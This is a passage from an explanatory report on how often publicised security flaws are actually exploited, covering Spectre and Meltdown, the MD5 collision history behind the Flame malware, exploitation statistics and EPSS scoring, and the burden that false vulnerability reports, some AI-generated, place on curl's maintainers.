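These attacks can be a threat even at low speed because the data worth stealing may be small. At 5.47 bytes per second, copying a gigabyte would take almost six years, but copying a 100-byte password hash would take less than 20 seconds. Finding the hash presumably took most of the 18 minutes.

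### Why there are no known attacks

One possibility is that the repairs worked, and the best evidence for this comes from Meltdown. When Lipp and colleagues tested KAISER, they could no longer read the kernel's memory. The main operating systems then adopted the same defence, and later processors did not have the flaw. A criminal who began work on a Meltdown attack in January 2018 would have had fewer and fewer targets.

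The repairs are a weaker explanation for the absence of known Spectre attacks. Randal (2023) argued in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that the repairs in common use protected against only a small subset of the variants. The repairs also cannot explain the lack of known attacks on computers that never received them. SecurityWeek noted in 2021 that many devices were probably still vulnerable, partly because the repairs slowed them down. If only the repairs had prevented attacks, some attacks on those devices should be known by now.

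Attackers may instead have had easier options. To use Spectre or Meltdown, they usually had to be running a program on the victim's machine already. From there, it made more sense to use an ordinary software flaw that gave them full control than to read memory a few bytes at a time. Voisin's example was Baron Samedit, a flaw in a standard Linux tool for running commands as administrator. The pirated copies of CANVAS contained more than 800 exploits, so a criminal with a copy could pick something more convenient than Spectre.

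This explanation is convincing for personal computers and most company servers, but less so for clouds. A customer who takes full control of their own virtual machine still needs a flaw in the barrier between machines to see into the one next to it, and there are fewer of those flaws to choose from. They could still try to steal the neighbour's password, which is often easier.

Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. The discoverers warned on their website that the attacks leave nothing in ordinary logs, and when addressing whether anyone had used them, they wrote "We don't know." A few careful operations, especially by a government, could have gone undetected. Widespread crime is much less likely to have escaped notice, because criminals would have had to put their programs on thousands of machines, and sooner or later someone would have uploaded one to VirusTotal and analyzed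 it, as Voisin did with the CANVAS exploit.

Researchers could test these explanations by setting up decoy servers with fake passwords that exist only in protected memory, then watching for anyone who tries to log in with them. If intruders obtained the passwords only from servers without the Spectre repairs, that would suggest the repairs were preventing attacks. If intruders broke into both kinds of server through ordinary flaws and left the passwords alone, the better explanation would be that attackers have easier options. Any use of a fake password without a matching log entry would point to an unnoticed attack. Decoys would mostly attract ordinary criminals, though, and would reveal little about a government with a particular target.

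Cloud companies are better placed to look for that kind of attacker. Spectre attacks disturb the processor in recognisable ways even when they leave no trace in the logs. *PerSpectron* (2026) proposes a detector that looks for these patterns and could switch on protections that slow the processor only when it suspects an attack. If a large provider ran such a detector for years and published results showing no attacks, that would be much stronger evidence of their absence than we have now. A stolen or leaked government toolkit could also settle part of the question.

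For now, the most likely explanation for the lack of known victims on ordinary computers is that attackers had easier options. The repairs probably mattered most for Meltdown and for clouds. But the lack of victims is a poor test of the original warning, because there would be none whether the repairs worked or nobody needed them. It is fairer to judge the warning by what a careful person could have known in January 2018. Meltdown could read nearly all of a computer's memory at half a megabyte per second, it worked on rented commercial servers, and a repair was ready. A cloud company that waited for the first victim would have risked its customers' secrets to save some speed. The owner of a closed supercomputer with no internet connection and only trusted users had much less to fear but, as Prout and colleagues complained, could still lose speed after installing a microcode update for some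 other reason.

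## MD5: a theoretical weakness that was later used

Spectre, Meltdown and several famous attacks on encryption have no known victims, but attackers did use a weakness in MD5, a widely used method of fingerprinting data. Cryptographers began finding weaknesses in MD5 in 1993 and broke it in 2004, though many people in the industry regarded the break as theoretical. In 2012 investigators discovered that spies had used the break to disguise malware as an update from Microsoft.

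### Hashes, signatures and collisions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as the file's fingerprint. MD5, which Ronald Rivest of MIT designed in 1991, produces 128-bit hashes. Software that signs a document usually hashes it first and signs only the hash, so a signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same hash.

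A collision is two different files with the same hash. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than hashes, but a good hash function makes them extremely hard to find. Rivest (1992) conjectured in *The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* that producing one for MD5 was infeasible.

A forger trying files at random would need about 2^128 attempts to match the hash of an existing file, but only about 2^64 to find any two files with the same hash, called a collision. For the same reason, a room of 23 people probably contains two who share a birthday, but probably nobody who shares yours. A forger who can find collisions therefore still cannot copy a signature from just any document, but has to prepare both files and get somebody to sign the harmless one.

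MD5 reads a file in blocks of 512 bits. It keeps a running value, mixes each block into it, and gives the final value as the hash. If two files of equal length reach the same running value at the same point, and everything after that point is identical, their hashes match. Forgers can use two kinds of collision, where "+" means joining pieces of a file end to end:

```
Same beginning:   MD5(P + C + S) = MD5(P  + C' + S)
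Chosen prefix:    MD5(P + C + S) = MD5(P' + C' + S)
```

C and C' are random-looking data that the forger has to compute, and S is any shared ending. In the first kind of collision, both files share the beginning P and differ only in the random-looking part. This is of little use for forging an identity, because both files would contain the same name. In a chosen-prefix collision, the forger picks both beginnings, so P can name the forger's own website while P' names a bank.

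### Doubts in the 1990s

The weakness that two researchers found in 1993 had no direct use. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin of the German Information Security Agency came much closer to a real attack. He could find two blocks that led to the same running value in about 10 hours on a Pentium PC. The blocks collided only from a starting value that MD5 does not use, so this was not yet a collision in MD5. Dobbertin (1996), in *The Status of MD5 After a Recent Attack*, wrote that his attack did not yet threaten practical uses, "but it comes rather close". He advised against putting MD5 into new signature systems.

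RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company for which Rivest had developed MD5, largely agreed. Robshaw (1996), in *On Recent Results for MD2, MD4 and MD5*, expected full collisions soon and gave the same advice about new systems. He thought vendors could replace MD5 in existing products "when practical and convenient", as part of their normal release cycle. He argued that signatures already made were safe because a forger would have to match an existing file.

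Robshaw was right about the old signatures, and his timetable was reasonable, since the first full collision was still eight years away. But his advice to replace MD5 when convenient set no deadline for finishing.

### From random collisions to chosen ones

Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented the first full MD5 collisions in August 2004. By 2008 an ordinary PC could produce one in seconds. Many practitioners dismissed the discovery as "practically irrelevant", according to *Attacking Hash Functions*, a web page written to refute them. They reasoned that collisions were harmless if a forger couldn't control the random-looking parts of the colliding data.

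In 2005 Wang, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger made two different certificates with the same MD5 hash. They hid the random-looking data needed for the collision in the certificates' public keys, which look random anyway, but both certificates still had to name the same owner. Lenstra thought people should act before a better attack appeared, and in *Further progress in hashing cryptanalysis* (2005) he advised them to stop using MD5 in certificates unless they had verified that other safeguards were adequate.

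Marc Stevens, a student at Eindhoven University of Technology, developed chosen-prefix collisions for his master's thesis in 2007. His method first searches at random for data that brings the two running values into a suitable pattern, then computes further blocks that gradually cancel the remaining differences. The method took far more computing than Wang's kind of collision but was feasible.

The remaining practical objection was that a forger has to know everything in the genuine certificate up to the collision before starting the computation, including the serial number and dates. The issuing organisation sets these, and people thought they would be hard to predict.

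### The forged authority of 2008

A certificate authority is an organisation that browsers trust to confirm who owns a website, which it does by signing a certificate containing the owner's name and public key. In July 2008 Stevens, Lenstra, de Weger and four others set out to forge a certificate that would make them an authority. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes how they did it.

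The researchers first collected more than 100,000 certificates from the web, of which about 30,000 came from authorities that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 of these had MD5 signatures. Six authorities had used MD5 that year, but RapidSSL had issued 97 percent of the MD5 certificates.

RapidSSL's certificates were easy to predict because the company issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the final button and numbered them in order. It usually issued 800 to 1,000 between a Thursday night and a Sunday night. The team bought a certificate on Thursday to see the current number, picked a number about 1,000 higher, and computed a collision for it. On Sunday they bought certificates until the counter was just below their target, then sent the real request at the planned second.

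The heavy part of each computation took about 18 hours on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles at a Swiss university, and the rest took three to ten hours on a good PC. Each collision needed somewhat more than 2^51 runs of MD5's block-mixing step. The team could make three attempts in a weekend, work that would have taken a typical desktop computer about 32 years. On the first three weekends, they missed the right second or another customer took the number they needed. They succeeded on the fourth weekend, after spending $657 on certificates.

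RapidSSL had signed a certificate for an ordinary website, and the same signature was valid for a second certificate that RapidSSL had never seen. This second certificate gave its owner the powers of a certificate authority. Anyone with the matching secret key could create certificates for any website, including sites that did not use MD5. To deceive a visitor, they would still have to redirect the visitor's traffic, for example with Kaminsky's DNS flaw from earlier that year. The team backdated the forged certificate to expire in 2004 so that nobody could misuse it.

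### Reassurance from Microsoft

Verisign, which owned RapidSSL, stopped using MD5 for that brand as soon as the team presented its work on 30 December, and promised to stop using it for all its customers' certificates by the end of January. TC TrustCenter, another of the six authorities, replied that the attack would not work on it because it used random serial numbers and no longer processed online requests automatically. CERT/CC advised, "Do not use the MD5 algorithm".

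Microsoft was calmer. Van Horenbeeck (2008), in *Information on Microsoft Security Advisory 961509*, wrote that attacks on MD5 "were never considered to be very practical". In the advisory, Microsoft (2008) acknowledged that the new attack worked but said it "does not increase risk to customers significantly". The researchers had kept essential details secret, Microsoft knew of no attacks, and most public certificate authorities had already abandoned MD5. Microsoft added that the problem was not a vulnerability in one of its products, listed the affected software as "None", and planned no security update. But it told certificate authorities to stop signing with MD5. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, Microsoft banned authorities in its certificate programme from using MD5 signatures as of 15 January 2009.

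The secrecy of the method was a good reason for calm that week, but it could not last. The basic theory had been public since 2007, and the team estimated that experienced researchers could repeat the work in a month or more. Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues published the improved method in March 2009 in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5*. Stevens released the code in June, believing that the major certificate authorities had stopped using MD5.

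Microsoft was also mostly right that authorities did not need to revoke their existing MD5 certificates. Sotirov and colleagues told website owners to do nothing for now, though they noted that any MD5 certificate might in principle be a forgery. The absence of known attacks was weaker evidence, because victims would have struggled to notice a good forgery.

Microsoft's claim about its own products turned out to be wrong, because one of its licensing services was still signing certificates with MD5. Sotirov and colleagues had warned that authorities involved in signing software might also be vulnerable, but they had not investigated any.

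### How Flame posed as Windows Update

In May 2012 the security company Kaspersky Lab, the Hungarian laboratory CrySyS and Iran's computer emergency team announced that they had discovered Flame, malware that logged keystrokes, took screenshots and recorded conversations near a computer's microphone, mostly in the Middle East. Kaspersky Lab reported in *The Flame* that the malware had infected fully patched Windows 7 machines, and suspected an unknown flaw in Windows.

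A computer infected with Flame could get others on the same local network to send their web traffic through it. When one of them contacted Windows Update, the infected computer supplied a fake update with a valid Microsoft signature.

The signature came from a certificate that the attackers had obtained through Microsoft's Terminal Server Licensing Service. Companies used it to authorise Remote Desktop, which lets people work on one computer from another. The service automatically issued certificates that Windows traced back to Microsoft, and nothing in them prevented their owners from signing software.

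Microsoft acknowledged in *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) that an attacker did not need a collision on versions of Windows before Vista, where an ordinary licensing certificate was enough to sign a program in Microsoft's name. Vista and later versions rejected these certificates because they contained a field marked as critical that Windows' checking software did not understand. The attackers used a chosen-prefix collision to create a certificate without this field. They put the unwanted data in an obsolete part of the certificate, which Windows ignored.

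Flame's developers had a harder time predicting the certificate's serial number than the 2008 team, because it depended partly on how many milliseconds had passed since Microsoft's server started. Their request had to arrive within a particular millisecond. In *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, Sotirov estimated that this made the attack 10 to 100 times more costly than the one on RapidSSL. The certificate they obtained was valid from 19 February 2010, about eight months after Stevens released his code.

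### A collision method of their own

Stevens initially assumed that the attackers behind Flame had used his code. Only the forged certificate was available, and the harmless certificate with the same MD5 hash is still missing. But collision data has a recognisable structure, and Stevens had written a program that could reconstruct the missing certificate's collision data from the forged one. He used it to discover that the attackers had used an unpublished chosen-prefix method. He told CWI that designing the method had "required world-class cryptanalysis", and thought the attackers had probably begun before his code came out.

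Fillinger and Stevens's *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* later gave a more measured account. The attackers were clearly experts, but several parts of their method were less efficient than published techniques, and there were "no indications at all of superior techniques". A collision took about 2^49.3 block-mixing steps, or 40,000 hours on one processor core. The best published method needed about 2^44.55 steps, roughly one twenty-seventh as many.

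Flame is a more worrying precedent than it would be if the attackers had relied on a secret breakthrough, because they succeeded with an inefficient method. About 560 processor cores could compute one collision in three days, which Fillinger and Stevens considered within reach of a university research group, though the attackers probably needed many attempts to get the timing right to the millisecond.

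### What the doubters missed

The doubters judged MD5 by the best attack available at the time. Their objections were reasonable, but none was a reason to expect that attacks would stop improving. Nobody had produced a full collision in 1996, but researchers did so eight years later. The objection that collisions were too random held for three years, and the objection that serial numbers were too hard to predict held for about one.

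Most of the improvement came from mathematics rather than faster computers. A simple random search for a chosen-prefix collision would take about 2^64.85 steps, according to Fillinger and Stevens. At the speed they assumed for Flame's creators, that search would take one processor core more than 200,000 years, while the method in Flame would take less than five. An attack can also suddenly become easier for everyone else when a researcher publishes code, as Stevens did.

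Doubters also tended to ask whether an ordinary criminal would bother to forge a certificate. A thief had easier ways to get bank passwords, but an intelligence agency that wanted to get into fully updated computers unnoticed had a good reason to do it. Kaspersky Lab concluded that a government had sponsored Flame. Fillinger and Stevens cited a Washington Post article in which unnamed officials described Flame as a joint American and Israeli operation.

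Finally, Microsoft had overlooked one of its own systems. It had already banned MD5 from new code, and its *Information regarding MD5 collisions problem* (2008) had urged other developers to abandon MD5 too, but the ban did not affect a service that was already running. Random serial numbers would have blocked the collision even if the service had kept using MD5. They would not have protected machines older than Vista, however, because Microsoft had made the more basic mistake of issuing licensing certificates that could sign software.

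Microsoft responded quickly once it knew of the forgery, releasing an update on 3 June 2012 that made Windows reject the certificates behind it. The licensing service also stopped issuing certificates that could sign code. Reavey (2012), in *Microsoft releases Security Advisory 2718704*, explained that less sophisticated attackers might copy the technique. The replacement certificates used SHA-1, another ageing hash function that Microsoft had told developers to move away from in 2008. This mattered less because Windows did not trust the new certificates to sign software.

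Flame had few victims compared with ordinary malware. Kaspersky Lab's first figures, which DW reported, included 189 infected computers in Iran and 100 in Israel. The company's later *Full Analysis of Flame's Command & Control servers* reported that 5,377 internet addresses had contacted one of the attackers' servers in about a week, including 3,702 in Iran and 1,280 in Sudan. It put the probable total above 10,000 victims, still far fewer than the Conficker worm had infected.

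The number infected through the MD5 collision must be smaller, since Flame could also spread through a printing flaw and stolen administrator rights, and it did not need the collision on older versions of Windows. The operators also deliberately limited the spread. They infected a few dozen machines at a time, examined what they had found, and removed Flame from the machines that did not interest them.

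Reavey wrote in 2012 that "the vast majority of customers are not at risk", and the numbers support that claim. They also largely support Microsoft's 2008 reassurance as a statement about the average customer. But the reassurance was poor guidance for a government office in Tehran, and it did not justify Microsoft's continued use of MD5 in a service that could sign software in the company's name.

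## How often disclosed flaws are exploited, and whether a name speeds repair

Attackers ignore most disclosed flaws, although spies eventually used the weakness in MD5. Estimates of the share of published flaws with evidence of attacks or attempted attacks range from about 1 to 6 percent.

### The share of flaws that attackers use

The lowest estimates come from catalogues of flaws with published evidence of an attack. Garrity's *State of Exploitation* found such evidence in the catalogue of the security company VulnCheck for 1.1 percent of the flaws published from 2014 to 2023. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed 103,229 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, catalogues listed 1,624 of them, or 1.6 percent, as exploited.

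The highest estimates come from sensors. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) combined data from four organisations that run intrusion detectors and decoy machines around the world. From July 2016 to December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws, 6.4 percent of the 192,035 published by then. The security company Empirical Security now tracks more than 18,000 exploited flaws, about 5.7 percent of all those published, according to its *Empirical Foundation*.

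Sensors find more exploited flaws because they count attempts. A sensor raises an alarm when traffic matches a known attack, even if the target does not have the flaw, whereas a catalogue entry usually requires somebody to investigate an attack and publish the result. The sensor studies also covered flaws going back decades, while attackers had only seven months to exploit the newest flaws in Mosk's sample. The lower figure is therefore closer to a minimum for real attacks, and the higher one to the share of flaws that somebody has tried to exploit, though both leave out quiet operations like Flame.

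A public proof of concept makes exploitation more likely, but still unlikely. Garrity found that 31 percent of all flaws from 2014 to 2023 had a public proof of concept, compared with 72.9 percent of the exploited flaws. That means about 2.6 percent of flaws with a public proof of concept were exploited, compared with about 0.4 percent of those without. Some proofs of concept may have been published after the attacks, so the difference may overstate how well they predict exploitation.

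The number of exploited flaws is growing more slowly than the number of published ones. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws whose first known exploitation came in the first half of 2026, up 10 percent on the previous six months. Over the same period, the number of published flaws grew by 45 percent. The ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4 percent, from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. But attackers still exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

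AI tools have contributed to the surge in newly disclosed flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American companies early access to an AI model unusually good at finding flaws. Mosk found that these companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology companies without access, but attackers exploited no more of the American companies' flaws than before. Garrity found known attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 percent.

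Rapid7 (2026) was more alarmed. It counted 146 newly disclosed high- or critical-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That is a worrying increase in the flaws that matter most, but they made up only about 0.3% of the roughly 48,000 flaws published in 2025.

### A few flaws take most of the attacks

Even among exploited flaws, attackers concentrate on a few. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* examined 75.7 million attacks that the antivirus company Symantec recorded from 2009 to 2012. The attacks involved 374 flaws in four kinds of software.

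| Software | Exploited flaws | Attacks using the top 5% of flaws | Attacks using the top 10% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 87 | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Office and email programs | 146 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Web browsers | 55 | 68.2% | 91.3% |
| Plugins, such as Flash Player | 86 | 24% | 31% |

In Windows, about four flaws accounted for more than 90 percent of the attacks. Allodi suggested that attackers are "work-averse" and have little reason to build a new exploit while an old one still works. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that 38 percent of recent exploitation attempts used flaws more than ten years old, and that half of all exploited flaws never appeared in more than 0.02 percent of organisations.

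This supports the view that attackers left Spectre alone because they had easier options. But Allodi's data came mainly from consumers' computers, and he warned that it did not represent targeted attacks. The data covered 75.7 million attacks, so a spy's single use of a rare flaw against one ministry would barely affect the results.

### Predicting the next month's attacks

A company with thousands of unpatched flaws has to decide which to fix first. Severity scores help little, because more than half of published flaws score 7 or higher on the CVSS scale, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new EPSS scores daily.

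Jacobs and colleagues described the third version, which collected 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, such as the vendor, the flaw's age, the words in its description, whether exploit code was public, and how often people mentioned it on Twitter. A machine-learning program used 6.4 million records of a flaw being attacked on a particular day to learn which combinations of this information tended to come before attacks. A flaw's score can therefore jump when someone publishes an exploit.

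Because the scores are probabilities, they can be combined. Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo (2024), in *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild*, did this for whole classes of programming mistake. If the scores are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the attacks are independent, the chance of an attempt on at least one flaw is:

```
1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)
```

If 50 flaws each have a score of 2 percent, the chance that someone will try to exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. This covers attempts anywhere the sensors can detect them, so the chance that any one company will be attacked is much lower.

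Cyentia Institute tested the third version of EPSS against later exploitation. Fixing every flaw with a score of at least 0.1 would have covered 80 percent of the exploited flaws, and about half of the flaws fixed would have been ones that attackers used. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more would have covered 37 percent of the exploited flaws, while the same effort guided by EPSS would have covered 93 percent. Empirical Security reported that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version, on a measure where random guessing gets about 0.025 and perfect ranking gets 1.

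These favourable results come from people involved in building EPSS. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) was more critical. It found that before flaws were listed in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, fewer than 20 percent of them had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5, and 22.4 percent had had no score. The test was a little harsh, because EPSS cannot score a flaw that is still secret, and Mell and colleagues found that 95 percent of flaws scored below even 0.1. Still, EPSS seems better at sorting flaws that attackers have already noticed than at predicting the first attack.

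### How long attackers take

Estimates of the time from disclosure to attack vary widely. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) presented data from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks exploited flaws, showing that the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Garrity's median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. Both medians exclude flaws with no known attacks, which are the great majority.

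Part of the gap probably comes from how the two sources group the flaws. The Zero Day Clock groups them by year of disclosure, so its 2026 figures cannot yet include the delay for a flaw disclosed in 2026 but first exploited in 2028. Exploitation in recent years therefore looks faster than it will once those longer delays are counted. Garrity grouped flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared, so his 2026 figure includes old flaws that attackers had only just begun to exploit.

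Recorded exploitation dates are also unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,756 flaws that had one. For about two-thirds, the date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. More than 1,000 of the dates fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a large batch, sometimes years after the attacks began.

Attacks often begin around the time a flaw is published, but they also often begin months later. Garrity found that 23 percent of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were under attack by the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that the median delay before someone posted an exploit on GitHub, a website for sharing code, fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025. But Cyentia Institute found that half of exploited flaws went more than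 four months without a recorded attack, so a first week without recorded attacks is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

### Which famous flaws were used

In 2018 Hanno Böck, a German journalist who covers security, started a public table, *Named vulnerabilities and their practical impact*, to track how many named flaws had been used in documented attacks. He counted a flaw as used if someone had exploited it successfully without the system owner's consent and a public description of the attack was detailed enough to be plausible. He marked nine of the table's 34 entries as used.

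The pattern is much clearer when the entries are sorted by what the attacker needed to begin.

| Starting access | Used | No documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to contact the target or send it a file | Slowloris, Heartbleed, Shellshock, Drupalgeddon, ImageTragick, EternalBlue, SambaCry, Drupalgeddon 2 | GHOST, Stagefright |
| A program already running on the machine | Dirty COW | Rowhammer, VENOM, Meltdown, Spectre |
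| A way to intercept, record or interfere with someone else's protected traffic or email | None | BEAST, CRIME, BREACH, TIME, CCS Injection, POODLE, goto fail, FREAK, Superfish, Logjam, DROWN, Badlock, HEIST, Sweet32, KRACK, DUHK, ROBOT, EFAIL, Bleichenbacher's CAT |

Attackers used eight of the ten flaws in the first row, one of five in the second, and none of 19 in the third. Six of the nine used flaws let an attacker run programs on a computer over the network. The US National Security Agency first used one of these, EternalBlue, and the creators of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya malware used it later. Of the other three, Heartbleed leaked memory, Slowloris knocked websites offline, and Dirty COW gave full control of a Linux machine to someone who already had limited access. Criminals combined Dirty COW with Drupalgeddon 2, which provided that limited access.

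None of the 19 attacks on protected traffic has a documented victim, but the next one could still be used. If each attack independently has the same chance p of documented use, the chance that none of n attacks has a documented use is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, which gives an approximate upper bound on p with 95 percent confidence. For 19 attacks, the bound is 3/19, or about 16 percent.

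Even that bound is too tight, because the attacks are not independent. CRIME, BREACH, TIME and HEIST all use information that leaks when data is compressed, and DROWN, ROBOT and Bleichenbacher's CAT are versions of one older attack. If the 19 entries amount to only ten separate ideas, the bound rises to about 30 percent. The three attacks on processors and memory chips (Meltdown, Spectre and Rowhammer) are too few for the shortcut. The exact bound for them is 63 percent, so the fact that all three went unused is almost no evidence about a fourth.

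Böck warned that his table could cover only publicly documented attacks. This matters most for the third row, because governments are well placed to intercept traffic and have good reason to keep quiet about it. He put an asterisk beside Logjam because of speculation that the National Security Agency had used it. His evidence for SambaCry came from decoy machines, so it shows that criminals tried to exploit the flaw but does not identify a victim.

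The table is also one person's selection. Böck reserved the right to reject attacks that had received too little attention or were purely marketing stunts, which would exclude some of the worst examples of hype. The MD5 collision attack, which did have victims, is missing. Exploitation also makes flaws famous, so the share of flaws in the table that were exploited, about a quarter, cannot be compared with the 1 to 6 percent for all flaws.

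Böck last changed the table in December 2021, and it lists no flaw from after 2018. It omits Log4Shell, for example, which attackers were using across the internet within hours of its disclosure in 2021.

### React2Shell: a recent alarm that was right

React is a library for building websites, and some of its newer features run on the server. On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw in how React decoded the data that visitors sent to those features. An attacker could run programs on the server without a password by sending it a malicious request. The flaw became known as React2Shell.

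React's developers released a fix and a public warning on 3 December. They rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity score, listed the affected versions, and said that sites whose React code did not use a server were safe (React, 2025). That day there were no public reports of attacks and no confirmed public exploit, according to Help Net Security's *Max-severity vulnerability in React, Node.js patched, update ASAP (CVE-2025-55182)*.

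Within hours of React2Shell's disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw attackers scanning for vulnerable sites and trying to break in, according to its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. In *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026) monitored two blocks of unused internet addresses that they had set up to answer incoming connections. They recorded no attempts to exploit the flaw before disclosure and a rapid rise afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reported that Amazon had identified two groups linked to the Chinese state among the attackers.

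JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency team, described one victim in *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026). Two days after disclosure, someone installed cryptocurrency-mining software on the victim's server. Over the next two days, other intruders added several remote-control tools. The owner found out only after someone replaced the website with a message, in four languages, urging people to install the patch.

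Like Badlock, React2Shell had no known victims when React published its warning. But an attacker needed only to contact the server to run programs on it, as with Shellshock or Drupalgeddon, so anyone who read the warning had good reason to expect attacks.

### Whether publicity speeds repair

The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* reported on a comparison of two flaws in the OpenSSL library by the security company Secunia. More than 100 vendors had patched 600 products within 40 days for Heartbleed, the most famous named flaw. A less publicised flaw that August, which Secunia considered comparably severe, affected at least 200 products, but vendors had patched only 75 of them after about a month. Secunia blamed the lack of publicity.

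The comparison is only weak evidence. Secunia also counted 800 products patched for an OpenSSL flaw disclosed in June 2014, more than for Heartbleed, even though Heartbleed received far more publicity. Perhaps vendors were still paying attention to OpenSSL two months after Heartbleed. The report did not include the number of products affected by the two earlier flaws, so we cannot tell what share vendors patched. Secunia also did not measure how many users installed the patches.

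Red Hat extended its doubts about the names Spectre and Meltdown to branded flaws in general. Of the many flaws branded in 2020, it thought only two deserved extra explanation for its customers. It also noted that scans in 2017 had found more than 200,000 devices still vulnerable to Heartbleed. Heartbleed's fame did not get every device fixed, but more might have stayed vulnerable without it. Red Hat's own record is better evidence that a well-organised vendor does not need logos to release fixes quickly. In 2020, it released fixes within a week of disclosure for 89 percent of the flaws it rated critical.

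The clearest case for publicity is Stagefright, a group of flaws in the software that Android phones used to process audio and video. Researchers at the security company Zimperium discovered the flaws and, according to Virus Bulletin's *Stagefright vulnerability leaves 950 million Android devices vulnerable to remote code execution* (2015), claimed that an attacker could take control of a phone by sending it one multimedia message. One of the researchers, Joshua Drake, presented the work at the Black Hat conference that August.

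At the same conference, Google's head of Android security, Adrian Ludwig, announced regular security updates, according to eWeek's *Android's Stagefright Flaw Returns, Google Issues Patch*. Kerner (2016), in *Stagefright Poses Serious Risks 1 Year After It First Surfaced*, credited Stagefright for the monthly schedule. Those updates also fixed unrelated flaws, so the alarm could have been useful even if nobody would ever have exploited Stagefright.

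According to Softpedia, Ludwig said in 2017 that no infections through Stagefright had been confirmed, although the flaw had put 95 percent of Android devices at risk. Google had an interest in saying so, but Böck found no documented attack either. Google had told eWeek that more than 90 percent of devices used a protection that places programs at unpredictable addresses in memory, which makes this kind of flaw harder to exploit.

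Publicity led Google to change its update schedule, but many phones still did not get the repairs. *Reflecting on Stagefright Patches* (2016) reported that 42.84 percent of the devices Zimperium had tested were still vulnerable to one of the flaws eight months after the first announcement.

A fair test of whether a name speeds repair would compare how quickly people patched named and unnamed flaws that were similar in severity, affected products and the access an attacker needs beforehand. Publicity can probably push a slow vendor into action, but without such a test there is little evidence that the name itself has this effect.

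### CVE numbers as proof of impact

Academics advertise a flaw by reporting its CVE number. Schloegel and colleagues found that 18.7 percent of papers at four leading security conferences mentioned a CVE in 2020 to 2024, up from 10.7 percent in 2010 to 2014. In 2024, one conference's programme committee cited CVEs as a sign of an impactful vulnerability in its published reasons for accepting at least five of the 19 papers that claimed them.

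About a third of the CVEs that researchers claimed to have discovered had no public confirmation or fix, but in many of these cases the details were still secret or the software had been abandoned. Schloegel and colleagues considered a claimed CVE potentially problematic if the maintainers had ignored or disputed the report or if there was too little information to judge. Only 13 percent of all the claimed CVEs fell into this group.

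Some of the disputed reports were based on a misunderstanding of what the software was for. One CVE described a function called "execute" as dangerous because it ran whatever command a program gave it, even though that was the function's purpose. Other reports assumed that the attacker started with too much access. Maintainers objected that an attacker would already need an administrator's password, or that the victim would have to install a malicious app despite Android's warnings.

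A few papers seemed to collect CVEs for their own sake. One claimed 61 CVEs, 32 of them for products that vendors had stopped supporting between 2013 and 2019. Another included three reports that the developers had closed as invalid before the researchers could have submitted the paper.

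## What false alarms cost the people who receive them

Someone has to read every vulnerability report, including the wrong ones. One of the most detailed public records of this work comes from curl, the data transfer tool that Daniel Stenberg maintains with a small team, most of them volunteers. Its code runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, so the team cannot ignore reports that look doubtful.

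### curl's bug bounty

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine flaws. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg counted 477 reports from roughly the first five and a half years. About 15 percent identified a vulnerability, 19 percent an ordinary bug, and 65 percent neither. He still considered the bounty a clear success because it had helped the team find and fix real flaws. The team could dismiss most of the bad reports within minutes, so they were not much of a problem. The ones that took the most time were long, well presented and wrong, and he noted that an AI could write those too.

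By July 2025, only about 5 percent of the security reports sent to curl that year had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 percent were "AI slop", meaning worthless reports generated with AI. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person team for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or 30 to 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so one convincing false report could use up all the time a volunteer had for the project that week.

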